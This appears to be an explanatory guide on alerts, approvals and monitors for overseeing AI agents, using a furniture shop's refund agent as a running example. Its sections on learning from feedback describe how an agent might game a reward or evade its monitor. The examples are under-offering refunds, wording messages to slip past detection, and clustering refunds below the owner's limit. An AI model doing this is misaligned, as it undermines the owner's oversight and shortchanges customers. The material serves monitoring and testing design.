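The circumstances can change even if the payment doesn't. Suppose she opens the noon alert at five, and the agent has since issued another $90 refund with Sam's approval. The month's total would now reach $1,610 instead of $1,520. The software should recalculate the total and ask again if it has risen. It should also check whether she has already refunded Mrs Hill by hand, so that Mrs Hill doesn't get her money twice.

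An approval needs an expiry time separate from the deadline for answering the alert. Tsipursky considers a five-minute permission for one defined action easier to audit than a permission that lasts all afternoon. Five minutes is plenty for a card refund that the agent can issue immediately. If the table must come back first, the approval could last two weeks but allow the refund only after the return.

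Exact matching can also generate pointless requests, such as asking the owner to approve again when Mrs Hill agrees to accept $150. An approval for "up to $180 to Mrs Hill for this table" would cover the change if the alert used those words. The recipient and the payment method should still have to match exactly, because a change in either is a common sign of fraud.

Tsipursky's article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment, but its argument doesn't depend on how people behave, because a program compares the two sets of details. The owner can still approve a bad refund, though, as with the digital wallet.

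### What current products offer

Feng and colleagues examined 22 agent systems and found many of the parts that such alerts need. Some systems let people interrupt the agent or take over its work, set their own rules for when it must ask, or inspect and edit what it remembers about them. Others have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent on sensitive pages such as a bank's website, though Feng and colleagues note that the user may become distracted.

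Few of the products below combine these parts in a way the shop owner could set up herself. The table separates notices from pauses. The rows on Claude, ChatGPT and Codex come from Michael and Roesner's tests in May and June 2026, and the other rows come from the makers' documentation.

| Product | Notices | Pauses | Who can set them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance AI | Email, Slack or Teams message when a task changes status, a tool fails or someone publishes the agent | The agent can hand a conversation to a person | Operator, through menus and the prompt |
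| Cloudflare | Reminders written in code | Approval with a deadline and escalation | Developer |
| Temporal | Not described in the example | Approval for risky actions, cancelled on refusal or timeout | Developer |
| Claude | Not tested | "Needs approval" setting, which Claude did not always follow | Operator |
| Claude Cowork | Not tested | Asks for access, such as to a folder | Operator |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Not tested | Asks before every action that has a permission setting | Always on |
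| ChatGPT, agent mode | Not tested | No permission settings for its remote browser | Nobody |
| Codex | Not tested | Asks by default; an optional automatic reviewer can decide instead | Operator |

Relevance AI's *Alerts* describes the notices that come closest to what a non-technical operator needs. On a paid plan, she can pick a trigger, preview the message and choose where to send it without code. The possible statuses include "Pending approval", "Escalated" and "Timed out", so she can learn that a task is waiting for someone. The introduction mentions alerts when an agent "reaches a threshold", but none of the three triggers the page describes is a threshold. She can get a message when the refund tool fails, but these triggers would not warn her when a successful refund takes the total past $1,500.

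Relevance AI also offers an "Escalate to Manager" tool. The operator switches it on and explains in the agent's prompt when to use it. This is a real handover, but it happens only if the agent recognises the situation, as with any question that an agent must decide to ask.

Cloudflare and Temporal have the opposite strengths. Both can pause reliably to wait for an answer, and can refuse the action if none comes. But a developer has to write the message, the screen with the buttons and the rule that triggers the pause. The shop owner would never use either product directly, though she might use an app built on one.

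The consumer products do pause, but give people little control over how long a permission lasts or where it applies. In their tests, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder during the session in which the user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail through its remote browser without asking, although the same kind of access needed permission in chat mode. Someone used to being asked in chat mode could reasonably but wrongly expect to be asked in agent mode too.

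With these tools, the shop owner could build a partial version of the refund alert today. She could tell a Relevance AI agent to escalate any refund that would take the month's total past $1,500, and set an alert for the "Escalated" status so that her phone buzzes. She would need a developer to put a check in front of the payment system to hold the refund when the agent miscounts or fails to escalate.

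## Using the operator's answers to improve the agent

The operator's answer to an alert decides whether one action goes ahead, but the software can also use it to change what the agent does next time or when it asks for approval. If the furniture shop's owner has approved every $220 refund for a year, she may reasonably want the requests to stop. But an approval is weak evidence that an action was right. In Yan's experiment, people who had set their own rules approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Software that treated those approvals as correct would have learned to allow most such actions.

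### What each answer shows

| Answer | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The action was acceptable | She didn't read the alert, or she was making an exception |
| Refusal | The action was wrong | The moment was wrong, she misread the alert, or she wanted more information |
| Edit, such as $240 changed to $150 | The rest of the action was right | She missed another mistake, or the change suits only this customer |
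| Reason | Which other cases she would treat the same way | She gave only part of the reason, or tapped the nearest button |
| Later complaint | The action harmed someone | The courier or the factory was at fault |
| No answer | Nothing about the action | She was driving |

People's answers don't always match what a task needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with which tools. Some requests included data that the task didn't need. Participants shared such data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary.

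Their refusals were also hard to interpret. Participants withheld a child's name in 65% of requests and passport information in 54%, although tasks such as identity checks often need this kind of data. Many of these people probably objected to sharing the data at all, so software that took their refusals to mean "the agent picked the wrong data for this task" would have misinterpreted them.

Wu and colleagues let people choose from four answers: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, and never share. On average, more than half of the answers included "ask next time", so people often did not want one decision to settle later ones. The shop's alert could likewise offer both "Approve once" and "Approve from now on". After a refusal, it could offer optional reasons such as "Wrong amount", "Not now" and "I need to know more", so that a refusal over timing isn't recorded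 as an objection to the refund itself.

Complaints are also biased, because customers may complain when they receive too little but almost never when they receive too much. An agent that learned only from complaints would become more and more generous. The owner also needs to check her own records, for example to see whether the customer actually returned the damaged table.

The software can apply an answer in five places, listed here from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

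1. a standing rule, which the owner can delete;
2. the threshold at which the monitor alerts her, which she can set back;
3. the agent's instructions or memory, where she can delete an entry, though the agent may already have written other notes based on it;
4. a model that predicts her next decision, which may need retraining without the mistaken answers;
5. the agent's own language model, where nobody can reliably pick out and remove one lesson, so undoing it means going back to an earlier version.

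### Turning one answer into a rule

Michael and Roesner found two research systems, IsolateGPT and GAAP, that store a person's decisions as rules and apply them to later requests. The difficulty is deciding which later requests a decision covers. For example, if the owner approves a $240 refund for Mrs Hill's cracked tabletop, a rule limited to those exact details will hardly ever apply again, but a rule that allows all refunds will cover far too much.

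A system called Janus automatically turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan reports that tests of Janus with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. The approval alone doesn't show whether the owner accepted the $240 because of the photo, because Mrs Hill is a regular, or because it was early in the month.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, let the person choose how far the decision extends. Their system, Conleash, describes every tool call by four things: where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (read, write, delete or run a program). When someone approves a call, Conleash offers a few wider versions, such as "this file" or "this folder". A later call runs without a question only if all four parts fall within an approved version:

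new call ⊑ approved call ⟺ source ⊑ source′ and destination ⊑ destination′ and sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′

The symbol ⊑ means "is the same as or narrower than", and the marks show the approved values. Suppose a user lets the agent read files in a sales folder. The agent can then search another file in that folder without a new decision. It needs a new decision to search the whole home directory, because the source is wider, or to delete a file in the folder, because the approval covered only reading. If several rules cover a call, Conleash follows the narrowest, and if the narrowest ones disagree, it prompts the user. The user can also set bans that no approval overrides.

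For a refund, the choices might be:

- this refund only;
- refunds up to $250 to Mrs Hill, on the card she paid with;
- refunds up to $250 to any customer, on the original card, with a photo of the damage.

The owner can see what each choice adds, and a refund to a different card would still come to her under all three.

On 984 mostly artificial task records, Conleash let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that should have been stopped or sent to the user. Li, Khabra and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and counted 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. Conleash caught 278 of them. An ordinary "Always Allow" for a whole tool caught none, because it approves every call to that tool regardless of what the call does. Claude Code's automatic reviewer caught 6, but it checks whether a call is dangerous rather than whether the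 user has already agreed to something similar. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless, so the comparison doesn't show that Conleash prevents more damage.

In a study with 16 people who used AI agents, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and in 13.3% with ordinary permission buttons. Conleash then let 41.9% of tool calls through without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred it. But 13 had said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and some may have chosen the wider permissions for the same reason. The results show that people will use permissions with limits, but they don't establish whether the limits people choose are safe.

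### Moving the alert threshold

A monitor that gives each action a risk score needs a threshold for alerting the owner. The software could automatically raise this threshold when there are too many false alarms, counting an alert as a false alarm whenever the owner approves the action.

In the shop's illustrative month, the monitor sent 32 alerts, of which 8 were about real breaches. Suppose the owner stopped 4 of those 8 and approved everything else. The software would count the 28 approvals as false alarms and calculate a precision of 12.5% instead of the true 25%. It would then raise the threshold too far. Some real breaches would no longer trigger alerts, so she could not correct the mistake by refusing them.

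The owner could give better information by reviewing ten past alerts once a month, at a quiet time, with the order and the customer's emails open, and marking which alerts she was glad to have received. The software would use these answers to adjust the threshold and ignore the answers she gave while serving customers.

### Adding to the agent's instructions or memory

Some lessons don't fit a yes-or-no rule. If the owner refuses a refund because "we always offer a repair first", the software can save that sentence and show it to the agent in similar cases. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, built a system called ARIA that does this while the agent is working:

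1. The agent makes a provisional decision on a case.
2. It answers a set of questions about its own reasoning, such as what it has assumed and whether it knows the relevant rule.
3. It rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. Unless the rating is high, it asks an expert, as long as it has questions left in its budget.
4. It saves the expert's answer with the date and the source.
5. It compares the answer with related entries and marks old ones as superseded or possibly outdated. If it can't resolve a contradiction, it can ask the expert again.

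When a new case arrives, ARIA ranks its saved entries by multiplying three scores: whether the entry is still valid, how recently someone confirmed it, and how closely it relates to the case. An entry that has been replaced scores zero, however relevant it is. In the shop, "offer 10% off for late deliveries" would drop out of the ranking once the owner replaced it with "offer free delivery next time".

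He, Li and colleagues tested ARIA on 11,846 real cases from TikTok Pay, a payment service. The agent had to decide whether a customer was the same person as someone on a watchlist. Only 156 of the cases were true matches. With GPT-4o, a much older model than today's, the results were:

| Questions the agent could ask | True matches found | Other customers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 70.5% | 65.4% |
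| 50 | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| 100 | 83.3% | 74.2% |
| 1,000 | 89.1% | 80.3% |
| As many as it wanted (3,121) | 94.3% | 88.1% |

The first 50 answers helped about as much as the next 950. This is encouraging for a shop owner, who is unlikely to answer 1,000 questions. The expert answers also mattered more than ARIA's method of choosing its questions. An agent that asked the experts about 1,000 randomly chosen cases found 85.9% of the matches, about three percentage points less than ARIA.

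The agent was still far from ready to decide alone. With 1,000 questions, it would have flagged 139 true matches and about 2,300 innocent customers, so only roughly 1 flag in 18 was right. The people answering its questions were also trained compliance staff, whereas a busy shop owner will sometimes answer late, inconsistently or wrongly. He, Li and colleagues warn that such answers could make the agent perform much worse.

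With 100 questions, ARIA found 83.3% of matches when experts could explain their decisions and 79.5% when they could only give the correct label. A "why" button may therefore be worth adding, even though it requires an extra tap, at least for decisions likely to come up again.

#### Learning from edits

An edit contains more information than a refusal because it shows what the owner wanted instead. The software can save her version beside the agent's draft and show both to the agent when it writes something similar. If she changes "We apologise for any inconvenience" to "I'm so sorry about your table" in several emails, the agent has a good example to copy, and misjudging her style would do little harm.

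Edits to amounts are riskier to learn from. When the owner changes $240 to $150, she may think $240 is too much for a scratch, or she may be trying to stay under her monthly cap. The agent should not guess which. After two or three similar edits, it could ask, "Should I offer about $150 for scratches from now on?" It should also not learn from the parts she leaves unchanged, since people often fix the part they notice and send the rest.

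A saved lesson, like any instruction in the prompt, can guide the agent but can't enforce a spending limit. The system should keep the owner's instructions separate from customers' messages, so that a customer's false claim isn't saved to memory as if the owner had said it.

### Predicting the operator's next decision

Wu and colleagues used their participants' answers to build a model that predicts whether someone will agree to share a piece of data. A language model receives the person's earlier decisions and details such as age and attitude to privacy. A second program finds people who made similar choices and gives their decisions to the language model, which then predicts "share" or "don't share" with a confidence score.

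The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. When Wu and colleagues accepted only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only 25.9% of requests, so the person would still have to decide the rest. The model was right 66.9% of the time without any of a person's past decisions, and 77.7% of the time with decisions from one to four earlier tasks.

Prediction is harder than these figures suggest. The test included only "always share" and "never share" answers, leaving out every case in which the person wanted to decide again next time. People agreed to share in 69% of the tested cases, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right slightly more often than the model was without any history. The model also granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, and a wrong grant usually matters more than an unnecessary question.

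Accuracy was lower for some of the data that matters most to a shop. For payment details, the model was right only 59.1% of the time, and most of its mistakes were refusing to share data that people had been willing to share. Accuracy also varied between people, and was 49% for one participant who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. The shop owner may be just as hard to predict, because she is generous with regular customers and strict about delivery charges.

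Correctly predicting the shop owner's answer would not show that the action was right. A model that predicted every answer in Yan's experiment correctly would have approved the same overreach the participants approved. Predictions are therefore more useful for sorting requests than for replacing them. The shop's software could put requests the owner would probably approve in an evening list and send those she would probably refuse to her phone at once, and she would still make every decision.

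### Training the agent's own model

The most far-reaching use of feedback is to change the language model itself. A developer collects approvals, refusals and edits, uses them to give each of the agent's outputs a score (the reward), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Sixty answers from one shop are probably too few for this, so the developer would have to pool answers from many customers. The shop owner's careful refusals would then be mixed with other people's careless approvals, and she could not separate them.

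Training also affects every task the agent does, while a rule about refunds affects only refunds. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists the reliability of agents that change themselves as an unsolved problem. A shop owner should ask her provider whether her answers are used for training, and whether she can stay on the current version of the agent while the provider tests a new one. A standing rule is a more predictable way to get the agent to follow her own conditions.

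### Should the limit rise after 60 approvals?

Suppose the owner has approved 60 refunds between $200 and $300, and nobody has found a problem with any of them. The software suggests raising her limit from $200 to $300, so that these refunds go out without a request. (All figures here are illustrative.)

If a share *q* of such refunds were bad, the chance of 60 good ones in a row would be (1 − *q*)⁶⁰. With *q* at 5%, that chance is about 4.6%, so 60 good refunds in a row would be unlikely if 5% or more were bad. The 95% upper bound on *q* is therefore about 5%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of cases, also gives 5% (3/60).

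This calculation assumes that the owner would have noticed every bad refund. If she notices only 60% of them, the 5% bound covers only the bad refunds she would notice, and the bound on all bad refunds is 5% ÷ 0.60, or about 8%. At Yan's lowest catch rate, 33%, the bound would be 15%. At the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, about 14%, it would be 36%, and she would learn very little from the 60 approvals.

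These bounds are the worst rates that the record leaves plausible, and the true rate may well be much lower. Whether to raise the limit depends on what she would gain or lose at each rate. The table uses the earlier cost model, with an average loss of $250 for a bad refund and the other values unchanged:

| Share of bad refunds | Cost of asking, per refund | Cost of letting it through |
|---|---|---|
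| 0% | $2.20 | $0 |
| 1.5% | about $3.70 | about $3.70 |
| 8% | $10.10 | $20.00 |

A higher limit would save her at most $2.20 per refund, but could cost her an extra $9.90. She would need about 340 clean refunds to be reasonably sure the rate is below the break-even point of about 1.5%. These refunds average $250, so her $1,500 monthly cap allows six a month. The first 60 therefore took at least ten months, and 340 would take nearly five years. By then the shop's products, its customers and the agent's model would have changed.

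The higher limit could also lead more people to claim $290 once they learn that the shop pays that much without questions. The 60 refunds came from customers whose claims all went to the owner, so they can't show how people would behave without that check.

The 60 approvals alone therefore don't justify a $300 limit. The owner could make a smaller change and add conditions that don't depend on how carefully she reviewed those requests. For example, refunds up to $250 could go out automatically if the money returns to the original card, the customer has sent a photo and the table is back in the shop. The agent could schedule these refunds for six o'clock and show her a list, so that she can cancel any of them before then.

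### How learning from answers goes wrong

#### The software learns only from the cases it asks about

In the shop's illustrative month, the monitor missed 2 of the 10 breaches, which were among the 468 actions it did not flag. The owner never saw these two, so the software could not learn to find them from her answers. Raising a limit makes the problem worse, because she stops seeing another group of refunds just when she most needs to know whether they are still safe.

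If the operator checked a random 1 in 20 of the unflagged actions, she would review about 23 a month and find a missed breach about once every ten months. She could find more by concentrating on actions that spend money or share data. After any increase in a limit, the software should also keep sending her a random sample of the refunds that no longer need approval.

#### The agent learns a stand-in for what she wants

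The same answers can fit several different goals. *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* (Saisubramanian, 2024) describes how an agent can learn a proxy, a goal that matched the feedback in training but differs from what the person intended. Overall performance scores may not reveal this. For example, a cleaning robot could score well for clean floors while spraying water on power sockets.

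Suppose the shop owner approved every refund request that came with a photo and refused those without one. The agent might learn that any photo is enough. The mistake would stay hidden until a customer sent a photo of an undamaged table.

Saisubramanian recommends checking what an agent has learned during training, before it is deployed. In one method, the system explains the goal it has inferred, a person judges the explanation, and the system corrects its estimate. A non-technical operator could do a simple version of this, in which the agent states the lesson in a sentence, such as "I refund damage when there is a photo", and applies it to a few invented cases, including the undamaged table. The operator needs the cases as well as the statement because an agent may not describe its own behaviour accurately.

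#### The agent learns to avoid alerts

An alert delays the agent's work, and a refusal may leave a task unfinished. If training rewards quick results or few interruptions, the agent can improve its score by preventing alerts without preventing breaches. It might offer a customer $199 when $240 would be fair, pay the rest as store credit, or word a message so that the monitor doesn't detect an address in it. This would be reward hacking, and the drop in alerts would look like progress.

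An agent could start working around the owner's limit even without training. If it has a memory, it might save the note "refunds over $200 take hours, so offer $195", which is true and helps the customer. The owner can look for refunds that cluster just below her limit. If 15 of last month's 20 refunds were between $190 and $200, and few were in earlier months, the agent is probably working around the rule. The developer should also leave the number of alerts out of the reward, and measure breaches from payment and order records that the agent can't edit.

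#### Limits loosen by small steps

Li, Khabra and colleagues use the term "consent erosion" for permissions that gradually grow beyond what a person first intended because the person approves requests out of habit. Each step may look reasonable. If the software suggests a 25% increase every few months and the owner agrees each time, five increases take her limit from $200 to about $610. She would probably have refused a single increase to $610.

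Comparing each suggested limit with the current one causes the problem, so each suggestion should also show the original limit: "You started at $200. This would be your third increase." The owner could also set a maximum in advance, such as $300, that no suggestion may exceed. The agent can tighten a rule as soon as she refuses a request, because a mistake would only mean she has to answer an extra request, but it should never loosen a rule after an approval unless she separately decides to.

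### Making a change she can check and undo

The software should present a rule change as a decision of its own, not as a small "don't ask again" box under a refund she is about to approve. For the narrower limit, the message could read (figures illustrative):

> **Change to "ask me before any refund over $200"**
>
> Refunds up to $250 would go out without asking you if the money goes back to the original card, the customer has sent a photo and the item is back in the shop.
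>
> Of your last 60 refunds between $200 and $300, 25 would have gone out this way. The other 35 would still have come to you.
>
> One in five will still come to you as a check. Your $1,500 monthly cap stays the same.
>
> This ends on 31 March unless you renew it.
>
> Start | Keep asking me | See the 25 refunds

The count comes from replaying past cases under the new rule. The replay should cover refusals as well as approvals, and it should start by showing her any case she refused that the new rule would allow. Huo and colleagues recommend using recorded traces in a similar way during testing, to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. A standing rule gives the same result on every replay, but an agent with a new memory entry or a newly trained model may handle a case correctly once and wrongly the next time. One successful replay is therefore much weaker evidence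 for those changes than for a rule. For any of these changes, replaying old refunds can't show how customers will respond.

Deleting a rule may not undo its effect. *AC4A* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, gives the example of overlapping calendar permissions, where removing one may leave the access in place because the other still covers it. Likewise, if the shop's owner had also allowed refunds up to $300 for regular customers, a $240 refund to a regular would still go out after she deleted the $250 rule. The software should therefore replay recent cases after a deletion too, and tell her which would still go through. It should also keep dated copies of the whole set of rules so that she can go back to last month's, though neither step recovers money the agent has already paid out.

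An expiry date limits the damage from a change the owner has forgotten. Conleash's rules can't yet express time limits such as "allow for today", but ordinary software can check a rule's end date before each refund. The change should also end early if the provider replaces the agent's model, because the past refunds came from the old one. If the owner doesn't respond by the end date, the $200 limit returns. She would probably approve a bare "Renew?" as quickly as any other request, so the renewal message should list the refunds sent under the rule, the ones she cancelled and the results of the random checks.

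## Testing the alerts and judging whether they work

Random checks and renewal dates show the furniture shop's owner how one rule change is working. She also needs to know how well the whole system works, from the agent's proposed action to her answer, before she relies on it and after each change.

### What to measure

Seven measures belong together in any report on an alert system:

- **Recall:** the hardest to measure, because nobody sees the breaches the monitor missed.
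- **Precision:** estimated from the owner's monthly review of past alerts.
- **Lead time:** best given as the share of alerts that left enough time to act. An average would combine a nine-day warning about the monthly cap with a one-second warning about an address into a meaningless four and a half days.
- **Catch rate:** best measured with planted test breaches, described below.
- **Legitimate work wrongly stopped:** harmless actions that the software blocks, that she refuses, or that lapse because nobody answered.
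- **Time spent per week:** including the time she needs to get back to what she was doing.
- **Share of all breaches prevented:** the result that the other measures should explain.

If a monitor flags 90% of breaches (its recall) and the operator stops 60% of the breaches she is shown, together they prevent 54% of all breaches (0.90 × 0.60), provided every alert reaches her in time. A developer who advertised only the 90% would leave out that nearly half of all breaches still happen.

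If only 80% of the alerts arrive in time, the share of breaches prevented falls further, to 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 43%. If the software automatically blocks a third of the flagged breaches and asks the operator about the rest in time, the share rises to 0.90 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.60) = 66%.

Improving one measure can make the overall result worse. The table compares three settings of the shop's monitor over a month with 500 actions and 10 breaches. All figures are illustrative. Each alert is assumed to take two minutes of the owner's time, and the catch rates account for her paying less attention as alerts increase.

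| Setting | Recall | Alerts | Precision | Catch rate | Breaches prevented | Legitimate actions refused | Time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 32 | 25% | 50% | 40% | 1.4 | 15 min |
| More sensitive | 100% | 100 | 10% | 33% | 33% | 5.4 | 46 min |
| Quieter | 70% | 14 | 50% | 70% | 49% | 0.4 | 6 min |

The monitor with perfect recall prevents the fewest breaches. A high catch rate doesn't prove that the alerts work either, because an operator who stopped every flagged breach would still prevent only 20% of all breaches if the monitor flagged only 20% of them.

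The owner and the developer should agree on pass marks before the first test, while they have no result to defend. For the shop, these might be that no address gets out in any test, that the system prevents at least half of all breaches, that the owner gets no more than three requests a day, and that no more than two legitimate refunds a month are stopped. If the system prevents too few breaches, turning some requests into automatic stops might fix it. Asking the owner to concentrate harder is unlikely to help.

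### Replaying past work

The easiest test is to run the monitor on traces the agent has already produced. Someone who knows the shop lists which past actions were breaches, without seeing which actions the monitor flagged, and a program compares that list with the monitor's.

Three months of records would contain about 30 breaches, too few to measure recall separately for each condition. The developer can create more by altering real cases, for example turning a $180 refund into $1,800, changing the card, or deleting an identity check from the trace. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends running tests several times with small variations, because an agent may respond differently each time. It also recommends testing both the final output and the whole sequence of steps, including whether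 the agent sends actions to a person when it should.

A case in the framework shows how to test limits on sharing information. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an agent that answers business questions for staff at the property company City Developments Limited. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually led each conversation towards forbidden material, such as a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

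A tester at the shop could ask, "Is Mrs Hill's table still going to Elm Road?" If the agent answered "yes", it would confirm where she lives without writing an address, so a monitor that only searches outgoing messages for addresses would miss the breach.

The developer should set aside one month of records for a final test, because a monitor adjusted to fit the other months will score better on them than on new work. A replay also can't show what would have happened after an alert. If the owner had refused Mrs Hill's refund, she might have written back, and the agent's later actions would have been different.

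### Running the monitor silently

During a silent period, the monitor checks live actions and records each alert it would have raised, without sending it. The owner reads the list once a week and marks the alerts she would have wanted. Before any alerts interrupt her, she learns how many to expect, and the recorded times show how much warning each would have given.

Live work can also expose faults that a replay hides. Suppose the payment system takes ten minutes to report each refund. In an old trace every total is already filled in, but the live monitor would use a total ten minutes out of date.

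A full month is a sensible minimum for the shop, because the refund cap is monthly and the total is most likely to reach it in the last week. Only the new alerts should be silent during that month. The ban on sharing addresses and the $2,000 ceiling stay in force, and a new agent can draft refunds for the owner to send herself, because letting an untested agent spend freely to test the monitor would be reckless.

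Silent running measures how well the monitor works, but not what share of problems the owner would catch. She reads the weekly list calmly and with hindsight, so her marks don't show what she would have approved with a customer in front of her.

### Planting test breaches

To measure the catch rate, someone has to put known breaches in front of the real operator. Anthropic did this with its paid testers, and the shop could use a similar method:

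1. Her assistant Sam, or the agent's provider, writes realistic requests that break one of her conditions or contain a sign of fraud, such as a refund to a card the customer didn't pay with.
2. The software adds them to her ordinary alerts at random times, with the same layout and sound.
3. It records her answer and how long she took. It keeps the test separate from the payment system, so an approval has no effect.
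4. Once she has answered, it tells her that the request was a test and which detail was wrong.
5. It also plants unusual but legitimate requests, such as a large refund with complete evidence. Without these, an owner who refused everything would get a perfect score.

The owner should know that she will be tested, but not when. These requests test only her reading of the alert. To test the rest of the system, Sam can write to the shop as a customer and ask for a refund on a table he never bought. If the agent proposes to pay, the monitor has to detect it, the alert has to reach the owner, and she has to refuse. Whatever she decides, the software still blocks the payment at the last moment.

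Of the tests where the agent attempts a breach, the share stopped before that last block is an estimate of the share of all breaches prevented. Tests where the agent declines by itself don't count, because they have no breach to prevent.

#### How much a small test can show

Suppose the owner catches 24 of 30 planted breaches. Her measured catch rate is 80%, but luck could easily have moved it. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is:

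(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate (0.80), *n* is the number of tests (30) and *z* is 1.96. The result is about 63% to 90%. If the monitor's recall is exactly 90%, the share of breaches prevented could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Even the lower figure is above the shop's threshold of one half, so 30 tests are enough for that decision.

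| Planted breaches | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

At one test a week, 30 tests take about seven months. The owner can't use them to tell whether a new layout has raised her catch rate from 75% to 80%. She can detect a large failure much sooner. Someone who catches 80% of breaches would miss all of the first three tests less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.8%). If the owner misses all three, she should stop relying on her approvals until she knows why.

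### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airport security has used planted tests for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. The screener presses a button when something looks suspicious and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture.

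In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. When the average detection rate was below 90%, a screener needed roughly 100 tests for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences for the screener. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 tests, depending on the period.

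The scores did reflect performance with real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose detection rate on the planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item. But screeners overall found only 79% of these items, a lower rate than for the planted images. A planted test is therefore better for comparing people or periods than for predicting how many real threats someone will catch, and the shop owner's 80% would probably be an overestimate too.

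Detection rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had got to know the pictures. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. Some pictures also look fake, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. Similarly, if Sam's invented customers all write in the same style, the owner will learn to recognise their messages as Sam's.

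#### The cost in trust

Buser and colleagues describe one way planted tests can mislead. Screeners who only ever see threats in test images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no test. Similarly, the shop owner might start to treat every strange request as one of Sam's tests. That does no harm if she refuses the request, but she might approve a real one out of curiosity, expecting nothing to happen. The software should therefore never reveal in advance whether a request is a test, and she should answer every request as if it were real.

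Staff can also come to fear their scores. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results, and the EU requires extra training for those below a threshold. A shop employee who feared a bad score might refuse every doubtful refund, which would hurt customers with valid claims. The airport study did not measure resentment or lost trust, so the size of these harms is unknown. They should be smaller for an owner who chose to test herself and is the only one who sees the results.

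Airports also have the advantage of volume. At this airport, 2.9% of bags contained a test image. At that rate, the owner's 32 alerts a month would include about one test, and 30 tests would take two and a half years. One test a week is more practical, but people find common targets more often than rare ones, so frequent tests may keep her more alert than she would otherwise be. That is useful while the tests continue, but the catch rate they measure may not last once they stop.

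### Live use and regular sampling

A system that passes these tests can start with a limited job. IMDA reports that Singapore's government technology agency first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested controls for the next phase, which extends access to other government agencies and later to contractors. The shop's agent could begin with refunds of up to $50 and move to $200 after a good month.

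The random checks of unflagged actions continue in live use. Suppose the owner checks 23 of the month's 468 unflagged actions and finds no breaches. She can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 12% of the unflagged actions were breaches, so the monitor could still have missed more than 50 that month. After a year and 276 checks with no breaches found, the upper limit is about 1.1%, or 5 missed breaches a month. The monitor correctly flags 8 breaches a month, so its recall could still be as low as 8 out of 13, or 62%.

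Random sampling can therefore reveal a badly broken monitor but can't confirm that a monitor works well, at least in a small shop. Checking all the riskiest actions is more practical. If 40 of the 468 spend money or send personal details, she could read them all in about twenty minutes a month. She should also compare the agent's refund records with the bank statement, which would show any payment that bypassed the monitor. Each missed breach should be added to the replay cases, to check that later versions of the monitor catch it.

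The alerts need testing again when something important changes. IMDA lists new models, altered tools, changes in the business and worsening performance as possible triggers for a review. For the shop, a new courier might justify a replay and a closer look at the next month's alerts. A new model behind the agent requires repeating all the tests, including a short silent period.

### Warning signs between tests

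Some problems show up in the ordinary logs long before the owner has completed 30 planted tests. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Few rejections may mean that people are approving actions automatically, and fast responses may mean that they are fatigued. Both patterns can have harmless explanations, so the owner should usually run a planted test before changing anything.

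| Warning sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in under two seconds | The owner isn't reading the alerts | Plant a test. If she misses it, move routine cases to an evening list and use automatic stops for the dangerous ones |
| No refusals for weeks | Habitual approval, or very few real breaches | Plant several tests. If she catches them, consider a quieter monitor |
| Alerts piling up unanswered | Too many alerts, or the wrong person, channel or time of day | Send fewer, name a second reviewer, and let unanswered requests lapse safely |
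| A sudden drop in alerts | The monitor has lost its connection, or the agent is using a tool that bypasses it | Run a harmless action that must always raise an alert, and compare the logs with the bank statement |
| The owner refuses actions, then does them herself | The condition is stricter than she intended | Replay the cases with her and rewrite the condition |
| She catches every planted breach | The tests are too easy, or she recognises them | Use subtler cases and a different author |
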